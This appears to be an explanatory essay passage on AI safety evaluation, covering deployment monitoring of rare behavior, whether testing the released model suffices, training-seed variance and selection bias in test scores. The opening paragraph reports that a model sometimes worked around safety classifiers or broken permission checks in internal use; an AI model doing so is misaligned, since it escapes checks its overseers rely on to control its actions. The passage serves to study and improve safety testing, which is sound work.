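Monitoring a model in use can reveal behavior too rare for a test to catch. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks when people inside the company used it. This kind of behavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Monitoring can detect a change in such behavior whatever caused it, but only after people start using the model.

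### Is it enough to test the released model?

A reasonable objection to all this effort is that evaluators test the model people will use, so its scores already include any effect of data order. If the model gives too many harmful answers, the developer shouldn't release it, whether the cause was the order, the data or a bug.

A developer doesn't need 25 seeds to decide whether one finished model is safe enough. The money would be better spent on more prompts, more answers per prompt and a wider range of tests.

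The objection fails when people use one model's test results to predict how another model will behave. A developer that picks a training recipe because one run scored well is assuming that the next run will too. A company that fine-tunes a released assistant adds another stage of training, and the original tests can't show how much of the assistant's safe behavior will remain afterward.

Safety arguments can also depend on how a model was trained. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic supports its case partly with experience from earlier models and partly with an assessment of how it trained the current ones. That reasoning is stronger if similar training reliably produces similar behavior. Chang and colleagues' results give it some support for small models, since reshuffling the data left their pattern of refusals almost unchanged. The support is weaker for a new pretraining run, which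 changed the pattern much more.

Even the released model's test score can be misleading if the developer used that score to choose it. Suppose a developer trains five versions with different seeds and releases the one that scores best. If half of the variance in scores comes from test error, the winner will score about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but only about half of that advantage will be real. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts gives a fair estimate without more training.
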